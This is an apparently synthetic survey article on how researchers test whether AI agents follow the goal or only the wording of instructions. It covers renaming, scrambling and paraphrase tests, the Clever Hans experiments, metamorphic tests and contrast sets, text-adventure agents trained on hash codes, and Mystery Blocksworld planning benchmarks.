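# Testing whether AI agents follow the goal or the wording of their instructions: renaming, scrambling and paraphrase

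## What the tests ask and how to read their results

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that receives an instruction and acts on it over many steps, for example by opening drawers in a simulated house, shopping on a website, moving a robot arm or editing code. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a check for success at the end of each, and report the share of tasks that an agent completes. An agent may complete many tasks because it works out what outcome the user wants and brings it about. Or it may have learned from thousands of similar training tasks that certain words, names and layouts go with certain actions, and repeat those actions whenever the words turn up. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents trained on recorded runs of stronger models and observe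 that both routes can yield the same score on the original task, so the score alone is not evidence for either. To tell which route an agent took, experimenters rename, scramble or paraphrase part of the task, keep the goal the same, and watch what the agent does.

Suppose an agent in a text-based simulation of a house reads "put the book on the side table". The agent finds the object that the simulation lists as "book" and carries it to the table, and the checker records a success. In a second version, the user asks for the "novel". The object is still labelled "book", and nothing else in the house could pass for a novel. In a third version, the user says "book" again, but the experimenter has changed the labels so that the simulation lists a ceramic bowl as "book" and the actual book as "item 4". A short description of each object makes clear which is which. In all three versions, success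 means putting the actual book on the side table.

The change from "book" to "novel" comes from *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which agents lost between a fifth and a half of their successes when the wording of household instructions changed. An agent shows *literal anchoring* when its behaviour depends on particular words or names in the instruction or the interface, and fails to carry over when someone expresses the same goal differently. Examples are an agent that fetches the "book" but walks past the same object when asked for a "novel", and one that delivers the ceramic bowl in the third version.

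*Instruction neglect* is the opposite fault, in which the agent's behaviour stays the same whatever the instruction says. If the book was the object to move in every training house, the agent may carry the book to the side table whether the user asks for the novel, asks for the bowl or types random letters.

Researchers have not settled on a name for either fault. Gu and colleagues call anchoring an "interface shortcut", and Kim and colleagues call it "lexical dependence". *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) calls neglect "counterfactual failures", while *LangForce* (2026) uses "vision shortcut" and "illusion of instruction following". *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot made nearly the same movements after reading "fdsgfdsgsd" as after a real request. Its full title uses the word "memorization", which could cover both faults.

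"Shortcut" is the broadest of these terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides the features of an input into those relevant to the task and the rest. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. The standard example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the water in the background. Relevance depends on the task, so the same background would be the right thing to look at if the question were about habitat. Similarly, a warehouse worker who reads "book" as a stock code should fetch whatever carries that code, whether or not it is ceramic. An experimenter therefore has to decide what counts as success before calling any behaviour a shortcut.

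Both faults appeared in one robot experiment in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The robot had to grasp one of two objects, one placed higher than the other. In training, the word "red" had been paired with a downward reach, but in the test the red object was the higher one. One model, GR00T-N1.6, took the correct object in 5% of trials, where chance would give 50%. A score that far below chance means that the word did affect the model, but by triggering the movement from training. Another model, Being-H0.5, scored 95% when the instruction was "red" and 45% when it was "blue", because it often took the upper object regardless of the instruction. A test that used only "red" would have made it look as if the model understood the word.

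### Clever Hans

The oldest model for such tests comes from animal psychology. Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a Mr von Osten, believed that Hans could read, count, add and name musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled whether Hans had these abilities, after the horse became a newspaper story in 1904.

Pfungst first ran trials in which nobody present knew the answer, so that a correct response could come only from the horse, Hans. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 8% of 49 trials when no human could see it, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each sum immediately with both numbers known, he got 29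 of 31. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or an unfamiliar procedure could not explain the failures. In one run with von Osten asking, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten could not see, then tapped 8 for the same card once von Osten had seen it.

In the second control, Hans wore blinders fifteen centimetres square while the questioner stood beside him, audible but out of sight, and then stepped forward into view. Hans got two (6%) of the 35 trials right when he certainly did not see the questioner, and 89% of the 56 trials right when he did. He wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. An earlier, smaller pair had given a less clear result because Hans strained to see and may have peered round the edge. In 39 of the 108 trials with that pair, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Von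 Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which would suggest that the horse needed no visual signs.

Pfungst then found the cue. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the count reached the right number, which stopped him. To confirm this, Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. This is a *cue-conflict test*, in which the surface cue points to one action and the goal to another, and the choice shows which one governs behaviour. The moved label in the household example is another.

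In the terms used for AI agents, the horse Hans showed instruction neglect. He did not respond to any question if the questioner stood upright, and he began tapping without being asked anything if the questioner stooped to write a note. Yet under ordinary conditions, Pfungst recorded 90 to 100% correct answers in his test series. *Clever Hans control* is now the general name for a test condition that removes a suspected unintended cue to see whether the subject still succeeds.

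In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained simple statistical classifiers on features such as the words and word pairs in each question. These classifiers could not reason about a question's content, yet on several benchmarks they predicted the right answers well above chance. Some language models also did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. This could mean that the models rely on the same cues, but the pattern was uneven and Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive. Showing that a particular model uses an available cue requires removing the cue or making it conflict with the goal, as Pfungst did.

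### Metamorphic and invariance tests

Software engineers developed a related method because the correct output of many programs is unknown. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking relations between a program's outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. On a large network, it is hard to verify that a route is the shortest. But if the program gives distance *p* from *x* to *y*, it must also give *p* from *y* to *x*, and an engineer can check that without knowing the correct distance. The program's distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must also add up to *p* for any point *v* on the reported route.

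The two relations catch different mistakes. A broken program that returned 7 for every pair of points would always pass the swap of start and end, because both results would be 7. It would fail the second relation, because 7 plus 7 is not 7. An agent that ignores its instruction would likewise pass a test that checks only whether its behavior stays the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language processing with a toolkit called CheckList. Two of its test types descend from metamorphic testing. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about wanting to fly there should not change a program's rating of the tweet's mood. Google's commercial service failed 20.8% of such tests on place names. A *directional expectation test* makes a change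 that should matter and specifies which way the output should move. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the rating more positive, but the same service failed 34.6% of tests of this kind.

The airline example forbids a rise in the rating but does not require a fall, so a program that gave every tweet the same rating would pass. This weakness becomes serious with agents. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which takes two questions with the same meaning about the population of England and replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one of them. A program that called the original pair duplicates must now change its answer. The equivalent test for an agent is to request a different object, and the agent passes only if it brings that object.

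Agents complicate the comparison because two runs can differ at every step and both be right. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) handles this by comparing end states. Two descriptions of a task form a metamorphic pair if they should leave the system in the same final condition, such as a meeting in the calendar, regardless of the agent's steps or the wording of its reply. By that standard, "put the book on the side table" and "put the novel on the end table" are a pair even if the agent searches the bedroom first in one run and the study first in the other.

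An invariance test can also fail because of a flaw in the test. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, covering 36 relations, with an average failure rate of 18% and rates of up to 80% for individual relations. It also warns that automatic paraphrasing may unintentionally change the meaning, and that two different outputs can both be acceptable. Some of the 18% must therefore come from flaws in the tests rather than in the models.

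### Contrast sets

A directional test checks one change at a time. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built small families of test items by having an expert make slight changes to an item from an existing test. These changes usually alter the correct answer but leave the wording almost the same. One original pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that one of them shows two chow dogs face to face, alike in colour and pose. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats", or "two" with "three", makes the sentence false. A program that has learned to answer "true" to every sentence of this sort gets the original right and every variant wrong.

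Let *x* be the original item and *d* a measure of how far apart two items are. The *local decision boundary* around *x* is the set of all items *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, each paired with its correct answer *y′*. A contrast set is any sample from this boundary. In practice, the expert judges which items are close enough to *x* instead of calculating *d*. Under the *contrast consistency* measure, a model scores on a set only if it answers every item correctly. It gets no partial credit, and it can't score by giving the same answer throughout if the set contains items with different correct answers.

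Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and ran a strong model of the time on each. On the photograph task, the model scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the altered items, and got 30.1% of the sets entirely right. On a reading task that involves arithmetic, the same three figures were 79.9%, 54.2% and 39.0%. The drop was smaller for sentiment in film reviews, where the figures were 93.8%, 84.2% and 77.8%. Human accuracy on the film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, so the altered reviews were not simply harder for people. On one of the other three datasets with a human check, however, human accuracy fell by 6.8 points.

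The lowest figure in each row does not measure the share of "real" understanding. The photograph sets hold about three items each, counting the original, so unrelated errors at the stated rates would leave only a little over a quarter of the sets free of mistakes, close to the observed 30.1%. A model that ignored the edits would instead have good accuracy on the originals, near-zero accuracy on the variants whose answer had changed, and near-zero consistency. The three figures together are therefore more informative than any one of them. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model makes mistakes on items similar to the original, but a pass covers only the variants that someone thought to write.

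*Language2Drive* (2026) applies the same logic to driving models by giving them opposed instructions for the same scene. A car that turns left whether it is told to turn left or right scores 50% on accuracy and zero on consistency. In many cases, a model carried out one instruction but failed the opposite one.

### What an experimenter can edit

An experimenter can change more things when testing an agent than when testing a sentence classifier. They can edit the instruction, the names of the actions that the environment accepts ("take", "open", "click"), the names of its objects, or the layout, meaning where things are and in what order they appear.

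How a test makes an edit matters as much as where it makes it. *Renaming* replaces a name with another meaningful one, such as "click" with "press". *Scrambling* replaces names with meaningless or misleading ones but keeps the rules the same, so "click" might become the meaningless "zork" or the misleading "delete". *Paraphrase* rewords the instruction without changing the request. A *swap* exchanges two things that are already present: two labels, two objects' positions, or the objects that two instructions ask for.

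An agent can still tell what a renamed action does from its name, but scrambling removes that clue, so the agent must learn what the action does from another source. If there is none, the test measures guesswork. In their test of tool-using agents, Gu and colleagues therefore keep a full description of what each action does and change only the name, once to a synonym and once to a meaningless symbol. An agent that reads the descriptions has all the information it had before.

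It also helps to separate the kinds of rewording within a paraphrase test, because an agent could handle new verbs but fail on new nouns, and a single average over all rewordings would hide that. Kim and colleagues vary the wording of the action and the wording of the object independently. "Set a book in the sidetable" changes the verb, "put a novel in the end table" changes the objects, and "the sidetable is currently missing a book" replaces the command with a hint.

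*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) shows that the kind of edit affects how consistent an agent's answers are. It compares rewordings (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes of presentation (a different order, different formatting, added distractors), with the two groups matched for severity. Across ten language models and three benchmarks, rewording made answers inconsistent 19.69 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did. After a rewording, the agent's first action usually stayed the same and its reasoning drifted from the second step on, so a test that compared only first actions would have missed most of the inconsistency.

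Knowing that an edit is a renaming, a scramble or a paraphrase isn't enough to tell whether it preserves the goal. After a *goal-preserving edit*, the same outcome still counts as success. A *goal-changing edit* is a small change after which a different outcome counts. Swapping the names of the book and the bowl preserves the goal if the user still wants something to read, but replacing "book" with "bowl" only in the user's request changes it. Whether replacing "book" with "novel" preserves the goal depends on what is in the house. If a novel and an atlas are both on the shelf, either one satisfies a request for a book, but only the novel satisfies a request for a novel.

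### Reading the outcomes

The table sets out what an experimenter can infer from a single result. It assumes that the agent succeeded before the edit.

| What the agent does after the edit | Goal-preserving edit (the user asks for the "novel") | Goal-changing edit (the user asks for the "bowl") |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves what now counts as success | Fits an agent that follows the goal, and equally an agent that ignores the instruction | The agent used the changed word; it may still depend on familiar words |
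| Fails without any clear target | Literal anchoring, or an edit that made the task harder or ambiguous | No verdict until the agent has shown that it can do the new task at all |
| Pursues the old target | The old object is still the right one, so this is success; if the label has moved, going after the old label is literal anchoring | Instruction neglect, provided that the agent is able to do the new task |

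Misreadings happen in the top row. Suppose three agents were all trained in houses where the task was always to move the book, and all are perfect on the original request. The first follows the goal, the second looks for an object whose label matches the noun in the instruction, and the third ignores the instruction and always moves the book. If the request is changed to "novel", only the label-matcher fails. If it is changed to "bowl", the label-matcher succeeds because the house contains an object with exactly that label, but the third agent fails because it still moves the book. Only the agent that follows the goal passes both tests. An experimenter who ran only paraphrases would therefore give the third agent a perfect mark for robustness, and one who ran only changed requests would give the label-matcher the same mark.

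An agent that does not read its instructions is a realistic possibility. In *LangForce*, a robot model trained without instructions and given only camera images succeeded on 44.6% of trials, averaged over 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the image usually revealed the task. Paraphrasing the instructions could not lower the image-only model's score, because it never received them.

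Robustness, meaning not reacting to a change, can be a virtue or a defect, depending on whether the change matters for the task. Research on image recognition drew this distinction first. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then found that defences that made a classifier steadier under irrelevant changes also made it less accurate when small changes altered what the picture showed. Both results concern images. If something similar holds for agents, a developer who trains an agent on thousands of paraphrases and rewards it only for behaving the same way each time could make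 it steadier but less attentive to the instruction.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, use the terms "good" and "bad" robustness for language models that write code. They gave six mid-2025 models fifty programming problems, edited in several ways. In one series they deleted a tenth of the remaining words at each step. In another they flipped a decisive word, such as "max" to "min", so that the original solution became wrong. They ran every answer against the tests for the *original* problem. After the heaviest deletions, which by their account removed about 90% of the text, the models still passed in 85% of cases. After flips, only 54% of answers departed from the original solution.

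The function name left in the prompt explains part of this, because a descriptive name can be enough to identify a well-known problem. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral placeholder, the median pass rate after heavy deletion fell from above 85% to 65%, and the pass rate after flips fell from 46% to 34%. On this reading, the two faults share a cause, since a model that relies on a familiar name will pay less attention to the rest of the request. A program that fails the original tests after a flip may have solved the flipped problem, or it may simply be wrong, and the models failed between 8 and 15% of the problems before any edit. The 54% failure rate after flips with the original names therefore probably overstates how often the models followed the change. Tests written for the flipped problems would have shown which programs solved them and which were wrong.

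## Text adventure agents trained without word meanings

An early scrambling experiment on agents, from 2021, used text adventures, which are games played entirely in writing. At the time, a typical game-playing agent was a small neural network that learned a single game from scratch. In Zork I, which began at MIT in 1977, the program prints a description such as "You are standing in an open field west of a white house", the player types a command such as "open mailbox", and the program prints the result. Players earn up to 350 points, mainly by finding treasures and putting them in a trophy case.

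Researchers valued text adventure games as tests of language understanding because players learn and do everything through words. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested that assumption by replacing the words with arbitrary codes, and found that their agent scored no worse on average.

### How the agent chooses a command

Zork I recognises 697 words and 237 sentence patterns, which combine into about 115 million possible commands. Most of them do nothing. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a program that connects learning agents to such games and can shorten the list of commands. Jericho saves the game, tries out commands that involve the objects present, and keeps those that change something in the game world. The agent then picks from the remaining commands, often fewer than a dozen.

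The agent in the 2021 experiment was a deep reinforcement relevance network, or DRRN, a design from He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. One part of the network, *f*ₒ, turns the description *o* into a list of numbers (a vector). Another part, *f*ₐ, does the same for each available command *a*. A third part, *g*, combines the two into a score:

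*Q*(*o*, *a*) = *g*(*f*ₒ(*o*), *f*ₐ(*a*))

*Q*(*o*, *a*) estimates how many points the agent will collect from now on if it gives command *a* in response to description *o*, with later points counting for less. The agent picks commands at random but strongly favours those with a high *Q*. After each move it receives a new description *o′* and *r* points, often zero, and these points are its only feedback. Training then shifts *Q*(*o*, *a*) towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*o′*, *a′*), where the maximum is over the commands available next and γ is a discount slightly below 1.

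A trained DRRN can act as if it understands what it reads. In a transcript published by Hausknecht and colleagues, the agent stands above an open trap door in Zork I. It gives "take all" a value of 28.88 and "down" a value of 24.94, so it first picks up the lantern and sword. The value of "down" then rises to 31.94, and the agent goes down into the dark cellar and switches on the lantern. A few moves later, it takes a painting for four points and immediately puts it down, although the painting would earn more points in the trophy case.

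He and colleagues had already tried a paraphrase test on a different game, *Machine of Death*, in which the player chooses among at most nine written options. Two people reworded almost all of the options after training. The agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5, and He and colleagues concluded that it was extracting meaning instead of memorising strings. But more than 80% of the words in the new options were already in the agent's vocabulary, and this version of DRRN treated a text as an unordered collection of words. For example, "Look up" became "Turn up and look", which contains both original words. An agent could therefore have done well on the test by attaching values to individual words.

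### Replacing the text with codes

Yao and colleagues trained DRRN on twelve Jericho games, with three runs per game and 100,000 steps per run. In one condition, they cut each description down to the location's name, such as "Living Room", and left the commands in English. In another, they passed every description and command through a hash function, which turns a text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but two texts that differ by one word give unrelated numbers. They used each number to seed a fixed random vector, which replaced the output of the text-reading parts of the network.

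The table also includes a version with an extra training task, the inverse dynamics decoder, which Yao and colleagues proposed as a remedy. A normalised score is the agent's points divided by the maximum for the game. Final scores are averages over the last hundred games of training.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Average normalised final score, 12 games | Zork I, final score | Zork I, highest score seen |
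|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRRN | Full text | 21% | 39.4 | 53 |
| Location only | Location name, commands in full | 12% | 29 | 46 |
| Hash codes | A code for each text | 25% | 35.5 | 50 |
| Inverse dynamics | Full text, with an extra training task | 23% | 43.1 | 87 |

The hash-code agent had a lower final score than the ordinary agent on only one game, *Zork I*. Its higher average comes mostly from *Pentari*, where it scored 51.9 against 26.5. Over the other eleven games its advantage is about half a percentage point, so the result is better read as showing that hash codes don't hurt performance than that they improve it.

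The location-only agent did much worse, although it could still read its commands. It could tell a living room with a closed trap door from one with an open trap door only by the list of available commands. The hash-code agent could tell these situations apart without access to any word meanings. For scoring points in these games, distinguishing situations mattered more than knowing what the words meant.

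This is possible because the agent trains and is scored on the same game. It meets the same situations thousands of times, so it can learn which action code to choose for each situation code. A simplified piece of Zork I with three situations illustrates this. The agent sees only the code numbers. Climbing through the window earns 10 points and ends the example, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

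| Situation (code) | Command (code) | Result | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| South of the house (41) | Go east (62) | Situation 87 | 8.1 |
| Behind the house, window shut (87) | Open window (90) | Situation 15 | 9 |
| Behind the house, window shut (87) | Go south (33) | Situation 41 | 7.3 |
| Behind the house, window open (15) | Go west (28) | Kitchen, 10 points | 10 |
| Behind the house, window open (15) | Close window (74) | Situation 87 | 8.1 |

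At first the agent picks commands at random. Eventually it gives command 28 in situation 15 and receives 10 points, so that pair gets a value of 10. The next time it gives command 90 in situation 87, it earns no points but arrives in situation 15, where the best command is worth 10. Command 90 in situation 87 therefore gets a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. By the same rule, command 62 (go east) in situation 41 gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. From then on the agent favours command 62, then 90, then 28, and climbs through the window without any information about windows.

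Yao and colleagues normally fixed the random events in each game, so the agent could have memorised a sequence of moves. They repeated the experiment once per game without fixing these events. Average scores fell to around 17%, but the ordinary and hash-code agents still did about equally well.

If scrambling the text throughout training does not lower an agent's score, a good score on the benchmark is not evidence that the agent understands language. This conclusion applies only to the level of play the agents reached. A score of 35.5 is about a tenth of the points in Zork I, and Yao and colleagues left out games in which DRRN could not score. Language may well matter in those games and in the later parts of Zork I.

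Yao and colleagues also blame the list of working commands, which leaves the agent with few enough choices to memorise. In an earlier study by Hausknecht and colleagues, an agent that had to assemble its own commands from patterns and words scored 9.9 on Zork I, while DRRN scored 32.6. Yao and colleagues recommend making agents produce their own commands and testing them on games they did not train on.

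### Scrambling in training and scrambling at test time

The hash-code agent received codes from its first move to its last. If someone changed the codes after training, so that the shut window became 56 instead of 87, the agent would have no learned value for situation 56 and would have to guess.

Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the original text of a game and then had them play the same game with the text reworded, either by an automatic paraphraser or by substituting synonyms and broader terms. Their hash-code agent learned Zork I but scored no points in either reworded version, because it relied on exact wording, and any change to a text gives it a new code.

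Another agent in the study read the text through RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on ordinary English, with its weights frozen. It scored as well on the reworded games as on the originals, which shows that the rewording had not made the games unplayable. When the researchers let the game's rewards adjust RoBERTa's weights during training, the agent scored lower on the reworded games. The training had moved RoBERTa's representation of "bloody axe" towards that of "kitchen", because both occur in a rewarded sequence early in Zork I.

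Scrambling during training therefore tests whether an agent can learn the task without language, while scrambling at test time tests whether what a particular agent has learned depends on the original wording. Zork I can be learned from codes up to a point, but an agent that has learned it that way fails when the wording changes. An agent trained on English might also use the meanings of words in a game that does not require them. The equal scores of the ordinary and hash-code agents show that the ordinary DRRN gained no points from word meanings, but it may still have used them.

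### Where meaning helps

The inverse dynamics decoder of Yao and colleagues is meant to make the agent keep more of what the text says. In ordinary training, the vectors only have to predict points, so the network can discard everything else. The decoder adds the task of working out which command led from one description to the next. Given the vectors for "a small window which is slightly ajar" and for the same window open, it must produce the words "open window". It can do so only if the vectors preserve something about the window. A further task is to reconstruct each command from its own vector. Training minimises the sum of the three errors:

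*L* = *L*(points) + *L*(which command was given) + *L*(reconstruct the command)

The agent also earns a bonus for visiting places where the decoder guesses badly, which encourages it to explore. On Zork I, its three runs reached highest scores of 54, 94 and 113, while no run of the other versions scored above 55. The exploration bonus could explain much of this difference, regardless of what the agent learned about words.

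A transfer test gives more direct evidence about the text representations. Yao and colleagues kept the text-reading parts of agents trained on Zork I and retrained the rest on Zork III, a related game with a maximum of 7 points. The version with the decoder scored about 1, and the version with random codes scored about 0.3. The ordinary DRRN scored lower than both, so its text representations seem to have been fitted to Zork I's rewards. These are small scores on one pair of games, but they suggest that the decoder helped the agent learn something about the text that was also useful in Zork III.

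In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of the problem need word meanings and which can be solved with codes. The current description often omits something the player needs to know. A player in a dark cellar, for example, needs to know where the lantern is, but that may appear only in the description of an earlier room. Their agent reads the current text as words and also receives codes for the names of neighbouring rooms and for the latest description of every room it has visited. These codes let it distinguish situations whose current text is identical.

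On six games, the new agent raised the average normalised score from 28% for the ordinary DRRN to 36%, a relative gain of 29%. On Zork I, the score rose from 39.4 to 51.2 points. The codes do not account for the whole gain, because the new agent also had the inverse dynamics decoder and an attention mechanism that matches words in the description to words in the command, and removing either lowered its score on Zork I. The hash-code agent from 2021 had already averaged 34% on the same six games, with *Pentari* again raising its average.

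When Gu, Yao and colleagues removed the text-reading parts and left only codes, the average score fell to 21%, or 58% of the full agent's score. The score on *Zork I* fell from 51.2 to 4.1 points, while the score on *Detective*, an easy game, fell only from 289 to 281. Exact codes for the state of the game, taken from Jericho, did little better, averaging 22%.

An agent using codes scored 35.5 points on Zork I in 2021, but a later version scored only 4.1 a year later. The earlier agent had separate codes for the latest message, the player's possessions and the location. Two situations with the same possessions therefore shared part of their representation, and the agent could use experience from one in the other. The later version used codes for the state of the whole game, so if a window anywhere in the game was open instead of ajar, the situation looked entirely new to the agent.

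Codes therefore help an agent recognise an exact situation, while text helps it apply its experience to similar ones. Text can help in this way even if the network hasn't learned what the words refer to, because two descriptions that share most of their words can get similar vectors.

Current language models play these games without the thousands of practice rounds that let earlier agents manage with codes in place of words. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) tests them on 25 classic text adventures, each in a single session. But a model's training data may include descriptions of a famous game. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested chatbots on Zork I, where the best reached about 75 points. In the middle of a maze, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that "The maze in Zork I has a specific solution", but it then proposed to search the maze systematically, so it may not have remembered the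 solution. An experimenter could test how much a model's score depends on such memories by renaming the rooms and objects at test time and leaving the map and puzzles unchanged.

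## Planning problems with scrambled names

The agents that learned Zork I from hash codes had to find out by trial and error what each code did. A planning problem comes with its rules written out, so an experimenter can scramble every name in it without removing any information the solver needs.

The standard example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand stacks blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the action is taken and the goal is met at the end.

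Researchers at Arizona State University developed the PlanBench benchmark in 2022. It contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It also contains a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "on the table" becomes "planet" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". A block with nothing on top is a "province", a block in the hand is in "pain", and a block that sits on another "craves" it.

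Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, print a three-block problem in both vocabularies. The yellow block is on the red block, the red and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to put the red block on the yellow one. In the disguised version, the red, yellow and orange blocks become objects a, b and c. At the start, object b craves object a, objects a and c are planets, objects b and c are provinces, and there is harmony. The goal is for object a to crave object b.

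The table gives the plan in both vocabularies. The last column uses the random strings from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

| Step | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | Feast b from a | wio5amhq7814n006 b a |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn b |
| 3 | Pick up red | Attack a | u64y1a9apusmslxb a |
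| 4 | Stack red on yellow | Overcome a from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj a b |

A solver can work out the disguised plan without thinking of blocks. Object a can crave object b only after an "overcome" action, which requires object a to be in pain. To put object a in pain, the solver must attack it, which requires harmony and requires object a to be both a province and a planet. Object a is not yet a province, but feasting object b from object a makes it one. Feasting also ends the harmony, so the solver must succumb object b to restore harmony before attacking object a.

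Both disguises scramble the names, but words like "attack" and "pain" have strong associations unrelated to the puzzle, while random strings have none. When Valmeekam and colleagues sent Mystery Blocksworld to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a safety filter blocked the answers as potentially dangerous content, so the researchers have no score for that model.

In most of these experiments, the model reads the whole problem and writes a complete plan without any feedback along the way. A program called a validator then simulates the plan, which fails if any action is impossible. The scores therefore measure how well the model plans in advance, and an agent that could see the result of each action might recover from some of the same mistakes.

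### From GPT-4 to o1

Disguised planning problems are older than language models. Drew McDermott introduced them into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular puzzles. Those programs, now known as classical planners, search through the states that the actions can produce and use names only as labels, so scrambling does not affect them. They are a useful baseline because if a planner solves both versions, the scrambling has left the problem solvable.

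Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the 600 problems to GPT-4 in plain English. It solved 210 with ordinary names, 1 with misleading names and none with random strings. With a worked example in the prompt, it solved 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. When the example also spelled out the state before and after each action, GPT-4 solved 54 problems with misleading names, or 9%. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each with ordinary names, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. The study did not measure how many people would have failed with misleading names such as "feast" and "succumb".

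As language models got better at ordinary Blocksworld, they did not at first get better at the disguised version. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but only 5 of the 600 disguised ones.

The first large improvement came with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested both models on all three versions and ran Fast Downward, a classical planner, on the same problems. The table also includes the GPT-4 results from 2023.

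| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers generated new random strings because the misleading version had been public for two years by then and might have been in o1's training data. They also changed the prompt format for this version, so the fall from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be due to the names alone. On a second puzzle, about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% with random strings.

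The o1 models also failed for reasons unrelated to names. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps. A score near zero on scrambled problems can therefore mean that the problems were already close to the limit of what the model could do.

### A planner that kept the old words

Huang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on eight kinds of planning puzzle, including Blocksworld, using 4,000 examples of each paired with correct plans. On new Blocksworld problems with plans of familiar length, 98.5% of the model's plans were valid. On disguised Blocksworld, none were valid or even executable. They also tried ten variations of the training, such as shuffling the order of the rules or adding reinforcement learning, but none produced a valid plan for a disguised problem, even with five attempts per problem.

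The model mostly ignored the disguised rules and wrote actions from the original Blocksworld, such as "put down object 1". The prompt mentioned neither that action nor an "object 1". Giving it the correct first action in the new vocabulary did not help. Agents trained to use tools can show the same fault with renamed tools.

The failure fits literal anchoring better than instruction neglect, since the model could plan Blocksworld problems only in the vocabulary it was trained on. It must have used the prompt on ordinary problems, because it had solved new ones with many different starting positions and goals.

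The actions the model wrote often formed a sequence that would work in ordinary Blocksworld. Huang and colleagues mention a more optimistic reading, in which the model recognised Blocksworld despite the changed names and answered in the familiar terms. But the objects in its answers did not correspond to those in the problem, so translating the names back would not give a solution.

### The frontier models of 2025 and 2026

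PlanBench problems are small and were available to anyone training a model. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. A domain is a set of rules that many tasks share, such as Blocksworld or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The new tasks were much harder, with hundreds of blocks in some Blocksworld tasks, up to 477, and more than 1,000 steps in some plans.

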